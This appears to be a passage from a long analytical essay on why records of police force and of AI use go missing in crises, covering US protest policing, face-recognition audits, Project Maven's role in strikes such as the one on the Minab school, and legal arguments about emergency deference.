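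The dates of Cleveland's force reports are harder to explain by workload. Officers there must report force by the end of their shift. The monitors reviewed reports from 29 officers, covering 76 separate applications of force such as bursts of pepper spray and projectile rounds. Sixteen of the reports had reached the system by 1 June, none arrived in the next five weeks, and the other 13 arrived between 8 July and 3 September. If officers had simply been too busy, the late reports should have started arriving in June as they caught up.

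The monitors thought it implausible that nearly half of the officers had each decided to ignore the rule. They worried that someone had told at least some of them not to file reports, but they found no such order. Their best guess was that the department had asked officers for reports long afterwards, then reviewed them in batches outside its usual system. Cleveland's police blamed confusion about how and when to report projectiles, which may account for part of the delay. But years earlier the department had turned down a separate procedure for demonstrations and assured the monitors that its officers would report all force.

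Officers probably used some force that they never reported. The monitors found a video of an officer firing several projectiles, but no matching report. Officers often use some force in an arrest, yet the force reports covered only two of the more than 100 arrests police made on 30 and 31 May. Under Cleveland's policy, an officer can lose their job for failing to report force, even if the force itself was justified. But none of the pending internal investigations concerned a failure to report, so *F* was close to zero in practice, although it was large under the policy.

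The inspector general found that unclear rules also contributed to Chicago's missing reports. In a mass arrest, officers could use a short arrest card to record lower-level force against someone resisting, but a baton strike required the full force report. Eleven directives dealt with force, and it was unclear which took priority. This confusion cannot account for all the missing reports, because community members described baton use as far more widespread and dangerous than the reports indicated. Their accounts may be wrong in places, but under the incentive argument we would expect the reports to understate baton use.

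Projectiles should be easier to count, because a department's purchases and its opening and closing stock can show how many rounds officers fired, whatever the officers wrote down. Denver's officers used up their first supply within hours, including about 30,000 pepper balls, and the department ordered another $202,341 worth of munitions between 29 May and 1 June. But it also took an unknown number from neighbouring forces and kept no log of what it used, so the total fired can't be calculated this way. Cleveland did not track its munitions either. Neither gap is good evidence that individual officers were hiding anything, but both removed a check on those who were.

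### Supervisors have something to lose too

Supervisors have the same incentive, because one who finds that an officer used excessive force may have to explain why nobody stopped it. Portland's officers documented more than 6,000 uses of force in 2020, and some of their reports used identical text for different encounters. The copied text alone doesn't show whether the officers were tired or avoiding specifics. Supervisors passed these reports anyway. Federal prosecutors found that they approved improper uses of force with little or no critical assessment, according to OPB's *Portland police report shows agency understaffed, unprepared during historic protests* (2021).

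Portland's police then audited themselves and concluded that officers had followed the force policy 96% of the time. According to Police1, US Department of Justice lawyers replied that the audit "lacked critical self-assessment". They noted, for instance, that the police had not reported each flash-bang grenade as a use of force. This kind of audit can only assess recorded uses of force.

Chicago sent the officers who review uses of force and investigate misconduct to help police the protests, which meant they might have to investigate events they had taken part in. Superintendent David Brown disputed that this weakened oversight. He said the department had kept these officers away from the front line and had procedures for conflicts of interest. Even if those measures worked, the officers could not review reports while they were policing the protests.

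### Were the records any better before?

The reviews would look much the same if police had always kept poor records and the protests had only prompted someone to check. Few figures from ordinary times are available for comparison.

The best comparison comes from New York, where the review board could not identify the officer in 609, or 43%, of the protest allegations it fully investigated, against 11% of its other allegations from 2020. At the 11% rate, the number would have been about 156, roughly 450 fewer. Because the same board handled both groups of complaints in the same year, this is good evidence of a decline in identification. It doesn't measure avoidance alone, however, because the board blames both covered shields and missing deployment records, and accepts that crowds and pandemic masks made identification harder.

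Portland also seems to have got worse. Federal lawyers had been checking its rules on force, training and accountability for years under a 2014 settlement. Levinson (2022) reports in *US Justice Department says Portland police continue to violate their own use-of-force policies* that the city first reached full compliance in February 2020, about three months before the protests, and then fell out of it. But a finding of compliance is a legal judgement about policies and procedures, and is weak evidence of the share of blows that officers recorded. The bureau may have been good at documenting a few hundred incidents a year but never have had the means to document thousands.

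Chicago's checks were weak well before 2020. Its rules required lieutenants to review one randomly chosen body-camera recording every day, but the inspector general found that they failed to complete these reviews between November 2017 and March 2018, CBS News reported. The office asked about progress in December 2020, and the department was still preparing a revised order the following year, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Chicago Police Department's Random Reviews of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2021). Officers who left their cameras off during the protests may have learned long before that nobody was likely to watch. Cleveland's monitors had also complained for some time that police there were slow to review uses of force.

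The protests therefore seem to have made records less complete in New York and probably in Portland, while in Chicago and Cleveland they at least partly exposed existing neglect. No city published comparable completeness rates for the protests and an ordinary month, so the size of any decline is unknown.

### Reason boxes and shared logins

When a body camera has a manual switch, the officer wearing it controls a record that might incriminate them. Most AI tools used in offices are better in this respect because the software fills in some fields automatically, and a detective can't hide those fields the way a New York officer could cover a badge.

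The user still writes the reason. An officer looking up a former partner can type a real case number and "robbery suspect". A program can easily flag repeated reasons, which are similar to Portland's identical reports, but it won't catch someone who invents a different reason each time.

A log reliably identifies who used the system only if people use their own accounts. If a busy unit leaves one account open on a shared computer, an investigator who follows the log can end up interviewing somebody who was across town, as happened to those who traced the riot helmets. Strict logging on the official system may even encourage users to search on a personal phone instead, if the phone is easier to use and nobody checks it.

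The Denver defence is much weaker for a search made at a desk. A detective running face recognition on protest images can stop for a minute to type a reason without endangering anybody. Soldiers choosing targets with AI under fire could still make that defence honestly.

AI also makes discovery less likely because people usually never find out that the police ran their photograph through a database, so they don't complain. By contrast, a person hit with a baton knows it happened, and New Yorkers sent the review board more than 750 complaints about the protests. For a false reason or an off-system search, *q* may be close to zero even in a quiet week, before any crisis lowers it. Reviewers would have to look for violations themselves, for example by picking searches at random and checking whether the case number existed before the search and whether the person searched was connected to that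 case.

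## Third view: no one built a record of AI use

On the third view, even honest staff with plenty of time would leave a gap, because they have nowhere to record that they used AI. A form designed before AI arrived may have fields for who approved a decision and on what evidence, but none for whether software suggested it. When someone asks about AI use during a crisis, the answer isn't in the files because it was never collected, even before the crisis.

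This view predicts a different pattern of gaps from the first two. If a form has no field for some detail of AI use, that detail will be missing from every file, in busy weeks and quiet ones, whether it would help or hurt the person filling in the form. Extra clerks and tougher penalties would then do little good, but adding the field to the software might fix the problem for every later use.

### Face searches that agencies could not count

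The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found such a gap in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). It surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers, 20 of which owned or used face-recognition systems. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems that belonged to states, cities, companies or other outsiders. Only one of the 14 knew which outside systems its staff were using.

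The GAO's auditors asked for information that most agencies had never collected. One agency had to poll its field staff, who answered from memory. Another first told the GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had made more than 1,000 searches. Six agencies reported running face searches on images of the unrest and protests that followed George Floyd's murder. The actual number may be higher, because 13 agencies did not track employees' use of outside systems.

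An agency with no way to track outside searches would miss one in a routine fraud case just as easily as one on a protest photograph, so the protests did not create this gap. Staff may still be partly at fault, since an officer may prefer an outside system precisely because nobody at the agency will see the search.

Some record-keeping has improved. The GAO told the 13 agencies to track outside systems, and nearly all of them agreed without reservation. Its 2023 follow-up examined seven agencies that used commercial and non-profit face-search services, and those with figures reported about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022. Civilian agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. But an inventory lists tools and purposes, so it would show that an agency runs face searches but not who ran a particular search or when. The Defense Department, where the best-documented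 cases of this problem occurred, does not have to itemise its uses.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three people at a US base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car. The blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away.

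That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that algorithms had helped to find the targets. Moore said the military had been using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, "to identify where there might be threats". The algorithms came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for AI in targeting.

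The military sent al-Rawi's older brother a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, and in a review released that summer it admitted one civilian casualty in the strikes. By then US officials had acknowledged both the death and the use of AI that night, but nobody had said whether AI helped pick the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi.

Reporters asked Central Command that question for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. A spokesperson first said that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

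Airwars treats the two statements as an apparent contradiction, but they can both be true. If a file has no place to record AI use, an investigator who reads it will find no indication of AI whether or not AI was used, so the first statement can be true even if nobody checked. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, including a set of more than 1,000 that the military released to The New York Times in 2022, and reports that they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets. Their main purpose is to decide whether a report of civilian harm is credible.

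Lack of time explains little here, because the strikes took one night and the military didn't write to the family until almost a year later. Avoidance is harder to rule out. Maven can hardly run without leaving some trace on its servers, so a log may exist that the investigators never consulted or that the spokesperson wasn't free to discuss. Officials who expect awkward questions about AI also have little reason to add a field for recording its use. Even if a log exists, nobody seems to have connected it to the process for investigating deaths, which is still a design fault.

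An older case also supports this view. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, a US helicopter attack on a vehicle killed two farm labourers, and a third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's algorithms had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The military had rejected Barakat's claim years earlier, and it never released the results of a second review. Shabibi adds that the number of strikes Maven has aided since December 2017 is classified, so the Pentagon might have a count that it won't share.

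Because the field is missing, outsiders also cannot judge whether AI makes strikes safer. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, uses AI to find the target in 500 of them, and kills civilians in 20 of the 1,000. If 15 of those 20 were AI-aided, AI-aided strikes were three times as likely to kill civilians as the others; if only five were, they were a third as likely. Without the field, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. In Somalia, where Maven also arrived in December 2017, Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. But an analyst who does not know which strikes used Maven can at best compare the periods before and after it arrived, and the rules and pace of the campaign may also have changed.

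The difference could be large. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain like western Iraq's, where the weather can suddenly change the landscape.

### What Maven does

Maven now combines image-recognition algorithms with the Maven Smart System, command software made by the data company Palantir. The Smart System lets military staff plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The software can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, and its built-in language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents.

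Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described Maven's work in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven merged radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also picked the unit best placed to hit a target and generated attack plans, including the munitions to use.

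Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April. Published accounts differ on Maven's part in this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes only that forces hit more than 1,000 with the system's help. Suggesting a target is a different job from helping to plan an attack on one already chosen, and no published record shows how often Maven did either.

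### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed about 120 children. Estimates of the overall death toll range from 156 to at least 175. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible.

The building had once been part of a naval facility, and the US military's target data still listed it as part of one. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital tool. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old.

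The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the GAO pointed to long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Here too, the fault existed long before the surge. A correct record existed, but it was in a system that the people choosing targets did not see.

It is also unclear whether anyone checked the data before the strike. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether that review included vetting. Albergotti describes another check, in which reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer-vision software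 to compare old and new satellite images. The software might have spotted the new walls and the separate entrance, but nobody has said whether anyone asked for it. A useful record would therefore have to show where people didn't use AI as well as where they did.

A different account emerged in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about out-of-date intelligence and that commanders had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". This fits badly with the idea that the crisis merely exposed a missing field. If the sources are right, the system flagged the problem, and people in a hurry at the start of a war overrode the warnings. A better design could have required them to give a reason for each override,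 but could not have made them heed the warnings.

### People, data or software?

Early accounts played down AI's part. In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed a human mistake that is common in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists from satellite photographs and other intelligence. They thought that before the war began, the compound was probably already on a list Central Command had built up over decades. They said AI mostly helps with moving or unknown targets. They also said a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

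The law professor Rebecca Crootof also holds the institution responsible. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Minab alongside two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan: one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism.

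The accounts had changed by September, when Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had named excessive use of Maven as a contributing cause, along with faulty intelligence and obsolete images, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists cuts to civilian-harm staff. Palantir has since emphasized protecting civilians more, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington.

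These explanations overlap. People can enter bad data, software can quickly pass it to a commander, and the commander can trust the software's output too much. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, which could be true even if staff relied too heavily on Maven. To weigh the causes, investigators would need to know what the software did with this target.

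| Possible role of software | Public evidence about Minab | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the site to the target list | Albergotti's sources think people had probably listed it in advance | Who or what created the entry, and when |
| Ranking it as a target for the first day | Maven can help rank targets, but no account covers this one | The ranking, and any change a person made |
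| Warning that the intelligence was old | CNN's sources describe alerts that commanders ignored | Each alert, who dismissed it, and why |
| Choosing the weapon and the unit | Maven can propose both, but no account covers this strike | The options on screen, and the one chosen |

A record of AI use has to name the step at which the software contributed. If all planning passes through Maven, staff will tick a box marked "AI used?" for every target, and an investigator will learn almost nothing from it about any of them.

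The record also has to name the software, because Maven has run on more than one company's models. A US government legal brief revealed that the military had used Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

Suppliers may not be able to fill the gap from their own logs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company does not know exactly how the military used its models and has no access to that information. He also said he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed at Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that it is hard to see how anyone could confirm the second statement given the first. Even a confirmed human decision would reveal little if the human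 had only seconds to make it, as Israeli officers have described in Gaza.

### An inquiry nobody can read

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a thorough investigation in March. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and, according to press reports, submitted their findings in April. In July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, asking for the complete report and an unclassified version within a week. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they say nothing justifies withholding an unclassified account.

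The intelligence side of the review was also slow. CNN found that the military had delayed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. According to CNN's account on KEYT, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database, was asked to join an initial, more superficial review. O'Connor reported on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

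Everything the public knows about the causes therefore comes from leaks, and leakers choose what to pass on. The inquiry may contain either a full reconstruction of Maven's part in the strike or a version of Central Command's answer about al-Rawi. A missing field would explain only the second. If the reconstruction exists, outsiders can't read it because senior officials have withheld it, which looks more like avoiding blame.

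### A civilian-harm programme already in decline

The Pentagon did once plan a better record of the harm its operations cause. In August 2022 it adopted an action plan on civilian harm, with 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. One was a data platform that would store reports of civilian harm from every command in a standard format. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, examined what became of the plan in an evaluation dated 13 May 2026. Its findings, set beside the start of the war, give this sequence:

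- December 2024: the programme's steering committee meets for the seventh and, as it turned out, last recorded time.
- February 2025: the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately propose to abolish or shrink parts of the programme.
- March 2025: one command has already given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties.
- 1 October 2025: the data platform is due to enter use but does not arrive, because the Army has stopped paying for it.
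- 28 February 2026: the war with Iran begins.

As of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision on the February proposals, but commands and departments had acted as though he had approved them. One official told the evaluators that they did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. Journalists describe the outcome more bluntly. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, writes that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If staff use that assistant to assess deaths, they will also need to record its part in those assessments.

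The Pentagon disputes some of this. Its policy chief told the evaluators that the department was complying with the law because it had named a responsible official and the centre the law requires still had full-time staff. The evaluators replied that the law also assigns specific work to that official and centre.

The cuts began a year before the Iran war, so the war did not cause them. The programme had problems even before the cuts. The steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and it tracked progress with a tool that relied on self-reporting and contained incomplete data. In May 2021 the same watchdog found that Central Command's paperwork on civilian casualties was too incomplete to show that units were following policy.

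But the war made the weakness matter far more. A staff member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, reports in Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* that staffing across the programme fell to about 10% of its original size, and that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from about ten people to one. In a Senate hearing, Cooper said the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he had spent the weekend assessing them with his team, and that only Minab matched a US strike. One analyst working round the clock for two days could give each case a little over an hour. Ten people might have done the job properly, although 13,000 targets in five weeks would have been hard for them to handle too.

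Officials had already widened this gap before the crisis, which then multiplied the number of cases affected. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the department is considering partially restoring the programme, and that the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 had all wanted to keep it intact.

Restoring the programme would not by itself produce a record of AI use. The military investigated al-Rawi's death before the cuts, when the programme was close to its largest, and could not tell whether AI had helped to choose the target. The data platform was meant to standardise reports of harm, but it would not have recorded the software's role unless someone added a field for it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask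 for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

### A label for AI-made intelligence

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and runs part of Maven, uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure label for AI-generated intelligence products. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the label in 2025, according to Airwars.

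The label takes little work, because staff design it once and software can attach it every time, even in a surge. It would help most in a case like al-Rawi's. If an AI-generated image report carried the label and the target file kept it, a later investigator could see that AI had contributed. But the label is useful only if it survives each step from the image report to the target database to the strike file, and the analyst's note about Minab did not survive the first. The label also doesn't show what a commander did after reading the report.

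Labeling AI work would probably have made no difference to the entry for the school, which appears to have been outdated human work and so would have carried no AI label. A planner in a hurry might even take a missing label as a sign that a person had checked the site recently. To prevent that, the target file would need to show the date of the last human check next to any AI label.

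## Fourth view: speed comes first and oversight can follow

Supporters of the fourth view think a gap in the record can be the right choice, whereas in the first three views it is a failure caused by lack of time, dishonesty or poor design. They think officials facing an attack should act first and explain their actions afterwards, because a late response would do more harm than a late report.

### The legal case for deference

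The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defended a legal version of this argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They claim that liberty and security trade off against each other, because a well-run government has already made every change that would improve one without harming the other. When a threat grows, they argue, the right balance moves towards security.

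Posner and Vermeule then argue that the executive (the president and the agencies under the president) is best placed to find the new balance because courts have less information and expertise. According to excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they think judges should accept an emergency measure if it has "any rational basis", which in practice means nearly always.

They accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies, but claim that governments do no worse than in normal times and that judges who step in may only make things worse. They answer the objection that frightened officials overreact by saying that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges panic too. A critical review, the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, questions whether a model built on rational actors fits real governments. For record-keeping, the weak point is the assumption that a government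 has already made every improvement that requires no trade-off, since an agency whose software could log its own use but doesn't has missed one.

Posner and Vermeule were writing about courts and legislatures, not logs, and a judge can defer to a decision while still wanting a record of it. Their argument even gives some support to record-keeping, because a good record would make judges better informed, though no more expert. In their opening post for the same *Online Symposium* (2007), they ask how the public can know that a president is using enhanced powers against terrorists and not against ordinary people. They answer that the public relies on elections, "limited public surveillance of government activities" and political competition. But voters and rival politicians can punish misuse only if they hear about it.

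### The Pentagon's case for speed

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for his department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins". He told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which applies emergency priorities even when there is no emergency.

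Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has made the same case, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also thinks the department has long used too little AI, as Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

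Hegseth's memo lists "blockers" to remove, including obstacles in testing, certification and data sharing, and other policies that slow the adoption of AI. It contains no instruction to stop keeping records. However, a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. That could include an internal logging rule if the board saw it as a blocker, but not a logging duty that Congress had written into law.

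The memo also requires new records. Hegseth ordered monthly figures on how quickly the main projects deploy AI, as well as measures of how much people use AI systems and what effect the systems have. Even in a race, he expects busy officials to give reasons when they slow AI down. An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

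If the usage figures count individual uses, they could give an inspector the total needed to calculate a completeness rate, a total most agencies lack. But they measure adoption, not whether anyone used the tool properly. They may also be too high, because future funding depends mainly on them and managers will want them to look good.

Commanders say that speed helped in Iran. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that AI tools sifted data in seconds and helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", the Arms Control Association reports. A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that commanders had once consulted eight or nine systems but could now use Maven to identify a target, plan the strike and carry it out "all from one system". US military officials believe this pace kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

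That is plausible, especially for mobile missile launchers. But Cooper and Stanley have an interest in the programme's success, and faster decisions do not necessarily save lives. To measure the gain, an analyst would need to know which targets would have escaped at the old pace. The military therefore cannot prove its case for speed without recording when the software proposed each target, when a person approved it and when the strike took place.

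### The argument as three premises

Applied to records, the fourth view rests on three premises:

1. Recording a use takes time.
2. In an emergency, lost time costs lives.
3. A later review can recover what the missing record would have shown.

If all three are true, officials should postpone the record. If the first is false for some part of the record, postponing that part saves no time. If the third is false, delay destroys evidence, and someone has to weigh that loss against the time saved.

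### Does recording take time?

Documentation takes time, as the medics' casualty cards showed, but an automatic log takes none of the user's time. When a commander clicks on a target and then on a way to attack it, the software can store both clicks, the time, the user's account and the other options on the screen. Moving everything into one system should also make the log easier to use, because an investigator no longer has to match entries from eight or nine separate systems.

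Typed reasons, by contrast, take staff time. At one minute each, reasons for the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day in Iran would take almost 17 hours, or 20 minutes for each of 50 planners. Whether planners can spare that time depends partly on how much the software has saved them. If the software cuts the planning of a strike from three hours to ten minutes, typing a reason takes one of the 170 minutes saved.

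### Does lost time cost lives?

A minute can be decisive when a launcher is about to fire or a medic has two patients bleeding at once. But many emergency powers work slowly. Posner and Vermeule's list of counterterrorism methods includes detention, spying and trials with fewer procedural protections, and these can last for months. An official who holds someone for that long has time to write down why. Speed also matters less in a strike on a building, such as the school at Minab, than in a strike on a vehicle, which can move.

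Haste can also kill people. *In Case of Emergency*, by the law professor Stephen Holmes (2009), describes two nurses preparing an urgent transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the medical chart, then they swapped and did it again. They took the time because the wrong blood could kill the patient. Holmes argues that urgency is the main reason for following rules in an emergency room, since staff have little time to think and people under stress freeze, panic or fixate on one danger.

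A defender of executive discretion might reply that transfusions are all alike, whereas a terrorist attack may be like nothing before it. Holmes answers that people make familiar mistakes even when they respond to a new threat. He concedes that rules work best when cases repeat, and that a bad rule can do harm. He cites Michigan's intensive care units, where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months after a five-step hygiene checklist was introduced. A federal research-protection office then prohibited the checklist because it judged that patients and staff had not given informed consent.

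The nurses' example shows that emergency staff need some records for the response itself, since the second nurse would have had nothing to check if nobody had written the blood type in the chart. It does not show that every form is worth the delay, because the nurses were reading a record rather than writing one for an inspector. Maven also depends on records, since it can read damage reports from one strike and produce a new target list within minutes. A commander who skips those reports to save time may bomb a target that has already been destroyed.

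### Can a later review recover what was lost?

Some evidence is still available long after the event. Satellites can photograph a destroyed building a month later, and a court file will show whether an arrest led to a conviction. But someone has to capture other evidence on the day or it is lost, such as the options listed on a screen, a warning the user dismissed, or what the user believed before seeing the result. Even after an internal investigation, Central Command could not say whether AI had aided the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

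Hegseth's strategy makes this kind of evidence disappear sooner. He wants the military to use the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, so it may have replaced the model in question by the time an inquiry starts. To test how that model would have handled a target, investigators would need the exact version, its instructions and the data it received, none of which they can get from interviews.

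A later review also needs a date. Posner and Vermeule write that the emergency, in the broad sense, never ends, because technology has left the public more exposed to terrorism than before. If they are right, an official who promises an account "after the emergency" never has to give one. A fixed deadline would solve this only if somebody enforced it, as the trauma team in Afghanistan learned from the medics' after-action reports.

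### Breaking the rule in the open

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross accepts that officials facing a grave threat may sometimes have to break the law, but wants them to do it openly. An official who believes an illegal act is necessary to protect the public may go ahead, but must then publicly admit it. The public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the official responsible.

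Bradley (2013), in *Emergency Power and Two-Tiered Legality*, sets out three positions on presidential power in an emergency. Under the strict approach, the normal law still applies. Under the accommodation approach, which is close to Posner and Vermeule's position, courts interpret the law more generously. Under Gross's extralegal approach, the official steps outside the law. Gross thinks this can protect the law in the long run, because an open breach leaves the rule unchanged, whereas a generous interpretation may stretch it permanently.

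Gross's position needs a fuller record than the others. Suppose a city bans face recognition on crowds, and after a bombing the police chief orders it anyway. A judge who follows Posner and Vermeule needs to know only that there was a bomb and that the bomber might have been in the crowd. Under Gross's model, the public has to judge the chief's breach of the ban. People would want to know how many faces the police searched, whom they stopped, how many of them had nothing to do with the bombing, and whether the chief had a lawful alternative. The chief could not answer most of these questions from memory.

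The model also relies on the chief to confess, and a chief who expects prosecution rather than thanks has a reason to keep quiet. Without a log that the chief does not control, the public would mostly hear about the breaches that are easiest to defend. Gross's approach also suits a few large decisions better than thousands of small ones, because no legislature could debate every face search in a crisis.

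### The commissioners' statements of 2020

In April 2020, the International Conference of Information Commissioners, a network of officials who enforce freedom-of-information laws, issued a statement that Australia's information commissioner published as OAIC's *Joint statement on transparency and access to information during the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020). The commissioners accepted that public bodies would move staff to protecting health and might answer requests for information more slowly, but they still asked for "good record-keeping".

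In May, the International Council on Archives (ICA) and the International Conference of Information Commissioners followed with a firmer statement, which they wrote together. According to its title, the duty to document "does not cease in a crisis, it becomes more essential". The full text, in Ombudsman SA's *COVID-19* (2020), calls on governments to thoroughly document their decisions, the basis for each and the senior people involved. The statement covers algorithms, code and data analysis as well as paper. The signatories worried that organisations were hurriedly adopting new ways of working without the usual means of keeping records.

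Archivists and information commissioners are likely to favour keeping records, and neither statement is evidence that governments kept them. But the April statement usefully distinguishes between answering a request late and failing to create a record. A requester can still get a document three months late, but only if somebody wrote it at the time.

### What can wait

The fourth view is right that some of a record of AI use can be written later. The table applies the three premises to each part of the record.

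| Part of the record | Time it takes the user | What a few days' delay can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account, software version and output | None, if the software logs them | Possibly all of it |
| Short reason, chosen from a list | Seconds | Evidence of what the user had in mind before seeing the result |
| Full written justification | Several minutes or more | Some detail |
| Outcome | A few minutes | Usually nothing, since it may not be known yet |

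Only the last two rows are good candidates for delay. The full justification also takes the longest to write, so postponing it saves most of the time that supporters of the fourth view want to save. A planner can pick a short reason before a strike and write the full explanation after the shift. A reviewer can then compare the explanation with the short reason and the log.

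## The US immigration surge of 2025 and 2026 as a test of the four views

The immigration enforcement campaign that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in American cities in 2025 and 2026 can be used to test all four views. Agents used face recognition on the street, and a federal court compared some of their written reports with video. The department also chose when to start and how many people to send. An agency that can delay an operation until its paperwork is ready has less excuse for leaving it unfinished than one responding to an attack.

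### Chicago and Minneapolis

Two DHS agencies supplied most of the agents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, works mainly at the border. Federal judge Sara Ellis wrote in *Opinion and Order* (2025) that ICE's deportation branch normally has about 65 officers in the Chicago area. In the autumn of 2025 DHS sent in more agents for what it called Operation Midway Blitz. Protests followed, and on 6 October journalists, protesters and clergy sued over the agents' use of force. Outsiders know so much about the agents' records because of this lawsuit.

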